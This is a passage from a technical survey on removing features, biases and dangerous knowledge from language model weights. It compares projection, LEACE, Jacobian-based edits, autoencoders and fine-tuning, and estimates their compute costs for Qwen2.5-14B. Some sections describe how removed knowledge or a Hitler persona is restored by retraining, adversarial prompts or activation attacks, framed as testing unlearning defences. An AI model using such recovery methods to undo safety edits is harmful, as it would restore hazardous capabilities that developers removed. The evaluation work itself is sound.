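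A third approach, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem appropriate, then removes the instruction after training. Dubiński and colleagues used it on data that had led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about its name. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so without the instruction, but the rate was close to 100% with it. Some instructions with the opposite meaning also brought the persona back.

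These results strengthen the doubt about Nadaf's training-time projection, which, like an inoculation prompt, was absent during testing. They also suggest that tests of weight edits should include prompts that resemble the feature's original source.

People may also search for prompts that make an edited model produce the removed material. Finding one may not show that the model retained the material because, as Feng and colleagues argued, the prompt may supply the answer. Failing to find one is also weak evidence that the material is gone. Xu and colleagues found that retraining could restore models that had collapsed after repeated unlearning, even though adversarial prompts and lower precision did not.

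### A hidden copy or a head start

Fast relearning doesn't by itself prove that the model still contains what the editor tried to remove. A model trained on chemistry and medicine will learn biology faster than one trained on neither. Retraining might also restore a tendency to answer in a certain form, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) names syntax as a hidden driver of unlearning failures.

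In the biology experiment, related knowledge saved about 25 steps of retraining. The model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles needed 350 steps to catch up, and the one trained on everything except biology needed 325. The model edited with RMU was 275 steps faster than the model without biology, which suggests that most of its quick recovery came from biology left in the weights, at least in a model of this size.

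Retraining on irrelevant text can provide even more direct evidence. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text. Models protected by circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that scrambles activations on harmful texts, quickly regained their knowledge of biological threats, but models trained on filtered data did not. The Wikipedia text didn't contain this knowledge, so the circuit-broken models must have had it already.

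Comparison with a never-trained model also helps show when a test is too easy. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above the 25% expected by chance. When O'Brien and colleagues optimised changes to the activations, even the filtered models did surprisingly well on multiple choice, but not when they had to score each answer separately. They suspect that the models learned a way of guessing from the attack. Without a never-trained model for comparison, the multiple-choice scores could have been mistaken for recovered knowledge.

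For individual facts, a stronger experiment would follow Deeb and Roger's definition literally. One could train two copies of a model on invented facts, with different answers for each copy, apply the same edit to both, and then retrain both on the same set of other facts. If each copy returns to its own answers, the edit left them in the weights, because related knowledge and a habit of answering would push both copies towards the same answers.

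Retraining on half the examples and testing on the other half works less well for a general feature such as sentiment, because almost any model will learn the feature from the first half and apply it to the second. The editor has to compare the edited model's relearning speed with that of a model that never represented the feature, and such a model may not exist. A partial substitute is to teach the edited model a new feature of similar difficulty. If the model relearns the removed feature much faster than it learns the new one, the edit probably left some of it behind, though the two features may not be equally easy to learn.

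### How permanent removal needs to be

If a researcher removes a feature to see how the model behaves without it, the feature only needs to stay inactive during the experiment. Whether the model can relearn it matters only if the experiment includes more training.

When a company removes a gender bias from its own classifier, usually no one is trying to restore the bias, so the classifier doesn't have to be as slow to relearn gender as a model that never learned it. But the company may later fine-tune the classifier on new data or round its weights, and the edit should survive both. The edit should also hold in the settings where the bias was strongest.

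The standard should be stricter for dangerous knowledge, particularly if the developer releases the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model. The edited model should be compared with one that was never trained on the material, with both given the same retraining data and computation. An edit can at most match that model, since even it can learn the material from other sources or read it in a prompt. In the tests by O'Brien and colleagues, no defence withstood retraining combined with a passage that contained the answer.

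If the weights stay private, the developer can monitor use and restrict fine-tuning, so hidden knowledge is less of a risk. A re-injection test then adds little unless someone can alter the activations. Deeb and Roger accept that making knowledge hard enough to reach could be enough for safety, but they prefer removal because nobody can try every way of reaching it.

For private information, one recovered address can be a serious failure even if the average recovery rate is low, so whoever edits the model should check individual facts as well as the average.

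## What each method costs to compute

Editing the weights usually takes the least compute of any step in removing a feature. Finding the right edit takes more, and checking that it worked can take more than both.

Qwen2.5-14B, the model in Nadaf's persona experiments, has, for example, a residual stream of width 5,120 and MLPs with an inner width of 13,824. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists 48 layers, with 40 query heads and 8 key-value heads. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, or about 28 billion operations in total.

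The running times for this model are calculated for a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations a second, a modest rate for data-centre hardware. Real runs can take longer because moving data also takes time.

### Static projection

Each layer has two writer matrices, the attention output projection with 5,120 × 5,120 weights and the MLP down projection with 5,120 × 13,824. Over 48 layers, they total about 4.7 billion weights. Projecting a direction r out of a matrix W takes four operations per weight, two to compute rᵀW and two to subtract r(rᵀW). The total is about 19 billion operations, fewer than the model needs to process one token.

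A complete projection also covers the embedding table, which brings the total to about 22 billion. Qwen2.5-14B has a separate unembedding table, so this doesn't change how the model scores tokens. Nadaf's third edit removes 12 dimensions instead of one. Removing that many from every writer matrix would take about as much computation as processing eight tokens. A laptop is enough, because the editor can load one matrix at a time and the largest writer takes up 142 MB at 16 bits per weight.

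Finding the direction takes about 75,000 times as much arithmetic as the edit. Henry used 250 pairs of texts for each concept. At 100 tokens per text, the model has to process 50,000 tokens, which takes 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, or 14 seconds. One run gives the activations at every layer, so measuring a direction for each layer takes almost no extra computation. Writing and checking the pairs probably takes longer than the computation.

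### LEACE

LEACE needs the covariance matrix of the activations as well as their means. Adding one activation to the matrix takes 2 × 5,120² operations, or about 52 million. Doing this at all 48 layers adds about 9% to the computation needed to produce the activations. Each matrix takes up 105 MB at 32 bits per entry, and the matrices for all layers take up 5 GB.

The whitening formula also requires an eigendecomposition of each covariance matrix. This takes roughly 10 × 5,120³ operations, or 1.3 trillion per layer, about as many as processing 48 tokens. For a single yes-or-no feature, the editor can skip the decomposition, because the simplified formula needs only Σ⁻¹s. Solving Σx = s takes about 45 billion operations. If the same texts carry labels for other features, the editor can reuse the work on Σ, so each further feature takes very little computation.

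The amount of data is a bigger constraint than the arithmetic. With 5,120 activations or fewer, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, and a linear classifier can often fit the labels by chance. A reliable estimate requires several times that many activations. Tokens from the same text are correlated, so 50,000 tokens from 500 texts provide less information than 50,000 independent examples.

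A common remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, but this can weaken the guarantee. For example, *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) analyzes a related edit that removes the k directions that best separate forgotten from kept data. If t measures the gap between the group averages that remains after the edit, a linear probe can explain at most t/(1 + t) of the variance, or 20% when t = 0.25. This limit requires the exact covariance of the kept data. The edits that the paper deploys add a constant to the diagonal, so they have no formal limit.

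### The full Jacobian

A backward pass starts with a vector at the model's output and multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian. For the earlier Jacobian with rows (1, 4) and (0, 3), starting with (1, 0) gives the first row, and starting with (0, 1) gives the second. Recovering the whole matrix therefore takes one backward pass per output dimension, as *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) notes. The published pseudocode for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* runs these passes for each prompt, and each pass gives one row of every layer's matrix.

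For Qwen2.5-14B, this means 5,120 backward passes per prompt. A backward pass through frozen weights takes about as much compute as a forward pass, so 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens would take about 48 hours.

Far fewer prompts may be enough. On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens outperformed the older lenses with as few as 10 prompts, both at finding intermediate concepts and in the effect of ablating them. More prompts improved it modestly. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the computation for 10 prompts as manageable even for frontier models. With so few prompts, it matters more that some of them activate the target feature.

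Fitting times reported by others vary mainly with the amount of text:

- *JLence*, a replication on an Apple M3 Max laptop, took about 90 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 13 minutes for one with 7 billion and 20 minutes for one with 9 billion. It used very little text, and its instructions recommend about 128 tokens for the largest model to avoid running out of memory.
- *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, used 100 prompts on the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which took about 11 hours on a laptop.

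If *JLence* used 128 tokens for the 9-billion-parameter model, the compute formula implies that the laptop sustained about 6 trillion operations a second. That is plausible for its GPU, so the formula seems about right.

Software can process several output dimensions at once, and a published script for Anthropic's *jacobian lens* library handles 32. Batching them uses the GPU more efficiently but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

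Keeping a separate matrix for each context takes more resources than averaging. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of four models, including Qwen3-14B, using eight positions in each of 96 prompts. Golden's detached Jacobian has one matrix per input token, which comes to 3.4 billion numbers for a 128-token prompt at width 5,120.

### One concept at a time

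Removing one concept requires only the matrix's transpose multiplied by the concept's score vector s, not the full matrix. In the two-dimensional example, one backward pass starting with s = (1, 1) gives (1, 7), the sum of the two rows, while computing the full matrix takes two passes. Averaging these vectors over prompts gives the same result as averaging the matrices and multiplying the transpose of that average by s.

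Cui and colleagues compute their concept directions with one backward pass per prompt, and *JLence* does the same for single tokens. Each pass gives the pulled-back direction for every module. The calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 prompts on Qwen2.5-14B.

The directions take little compute to calculate, so it is practical to recalculate them after each edit. Repeating the calculation for all 96 writer matrices would take less than two hours.

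The full matrix is worth computing only when the editor needs thousands of directions or doesn't know the concepts in advance. Once the editor has the matrix, each new concept takes only one matrix-vector product per layer.

Finding how a change along a direction u affects the output requires the product Ju. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) computes it by differentiating twice, which also takes a constant number of passes. The fast attention code that models normally use doesn't support second derivatives, so this calculation needs slower attention code.

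### Estimating the Jacobian with random projections

Random projections can estimate the full matrix J with fewer passes. The editor draws a vector g whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, runs a backward pass to get Jᵀg, and forms the matrix g(Jᵀg)ᵀ, which equals J on average. In the example, g = (1, 1) gives the rows (1, 7) and (1, 7), while g = (1, −1) gives the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The average of these two matrices has rows (1, 4) and (0, 3), which is J.

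In a wide model, a few draws give a very noisy estimate. With m draws at width d, the typical error is √((d − 1)/m) times the size of the matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *jspace-lenses*, a collection of fitted matrices, used 32 projections and 1,000 prompts for Qwen2.5-7B, which has width 3,584. The error for a single prompt would be more than ten times the size of the matrix. Drawing new vectors for every prompt would reduce the error of the average over all 1,000 prompts to about a third of the size of the matrix, or somewhat more if the Jacobian varies between prompts. Reusing the same 32 vectors would be much worse, because the estimate could have a rank of at most 32.

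*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* pulls the same 32 random vectors back through the Jacobian at each of 24 training checkpoints. This shows how the Jacobian changes during training without reconstructing it. The paper includes full matrices only for the final model.

For Qwen2.5-14B, with prompts of 128 tokens, the options compare as follows.

| Calculation | Prompts | Backward passes | Estimated time |
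| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full matrix | 1,000 | 5,120,000 | 48 hours |
| Full matrix | 10 | 51,200 | 29 minutes |
| Random projections, 32 per prompt | 1,000 | 32,000 | 19 minutes |
| One concept | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 minute |

Random projections are a poor choice for removing a few known concepts, because the same 32 passes per prompt could pull back 32 chosen concepts with no projection error.

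### Sparse autoencoders and fine-tuning

Training sparse autoencoders can take more compute than any of these calculations. Suppose an autoencoder with 65,536 features is trained on a billion tokens of activations from the middle layer of Qwen2.5-14B. Training takes about 11 hours, and running the model to produce the activations takes another 37. Training one autoencoder for each of the 48 layers would take about 25 days, even if one run of the model supplied activations for every layer. Together, the autoencoders would have 32 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model.

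Most of this computation is unnecessary if someone has already published suitable autoencoders. PISCES has to pass all 663,552 of this model's MLP vectors through an autoencoder, but the arithmetic takes only about five seconds. Finding the words that each feature promotes takes about another minute and is done only once. After that, most of the work for each topic is checking features by hand and searching for good settings. EMBER doesn't use an autoencoder and needs only its 600 sentences per topic.

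Fine-tuning takes about six operations per weight for each token, or 14 minutes per million tokens for this model. Low-rank adapters reduce that to about nine minutes, because the frozen weights need no gradients of their own. The proportional saving in memory is much larger. Full fine-tuning with a standard optimiser needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 236 GB, while the frozen 16-bit weights take about 30 GB. Methods that also compare the edited model with the original on text where behaviour should stay the same need extra forward passes. Fine-tuning usually has to be repeated for each new target, unlike computing a covariance matrix or training an autoencoder.

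### Cost while the model runs

Static projection, DV-Lens, PISCES and fine-tuning put the change into the weights, so the edited model runs at its original speed. (Adapters add a little work until the developer merges them into the weights.)

At run time, LEACE needs about 20,000 operations per token at each layer to remove a yes-or-no feature. Applying it at all 48 layers adds about a million operations per token, a 0.004% increase in computation. The percentage increase in run time can be larger, because starting many small calculations on a GPU takes time.

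UNBIND also takes little compute to run. Shan and colleagues store two vectors and a few numbers, and generating text requires no gradients. MANCE takes much more compute because it searches for similar activations. Comparing one activation with 50,000 stored ones takes about 500 million operations, or 2% of the compute needed to process a token. The method may repeat this comparison at every step.

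### Cost of verification

Testing an edit can take far more computation than making it. In their extraction tests, Shan and colleagues generated five completions for each of six kinds of prompt on 300 pieces of code, or 9,000 completions for every method and setting. At the limit of 256 tokens per completion, that is 2.3 million tokens. Generating them on Qwen2.5-14B would take at least 11 minutes and about 3.5 million times as many operations as a static projection. Repeating the test with ten random directions as controls would bring the total to about two hours.

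Choosing the settings takes more compute. Cui and colleagues tested ten concepts, six choices of matrices, three kinds of edit and eight fractions of columns, which makes 1,440 combinations per model before varying the strength.

How long a relearning test takes depends on how much retraining the editor expects a determined attacker to do. Deeb and Roger retrained on 628 short questions. At 50 tokens each, one pass through them would take about half a minute on this model. Retraining on the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would take about three days, and retraining a comparison model would take another three.

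Few people who edit a model have the compute to train a comparison model that never learned the feature. Pretraining a model of this size on 10 trillion tokens would take a thousand GPUs more than three months.

### The methods compared

The times are estimates for Qwen2.5-14B on one GPU and exclude verification.

| Method | Data needed | Computation | Running cost | Main blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
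| Static projection | A few hundred matched pairs of texts | 14 seconds to find the direction, under a second of arithmetic for the edit | None | Copies of the feature along other directions |
| LEACE at every layer | Labelled texts giving well over 5,120 activations | Under a minute for 50,000 tokens | About 0.004% more arithmetic | Nonlinear readers and subgroups |
| Jacobian-based edit, one concept | Words for the concept and up to 1,000 prompts | About 1 minute per concept | None | Backup components that are inactive before the edit |
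| Jacobian-based edit, full matrix | 10 to 1,000 prompts | 29 minutes to 48 hours once, then very little per concept | None | The same backups, and features inactive in the prompts |
| Deleting autoencoder features | A billion tokens, or published autoencoders | About 25 days once, or about a minute with published autoencoders | None | Parts of the topic that the autoencoder misses or mixes with others |
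| Fine-tuning | Texts to forget and texts to keep | 9 to 14 minutes per million tokens, for each target | None after merging | Hidden knowledge that retraining brings back |
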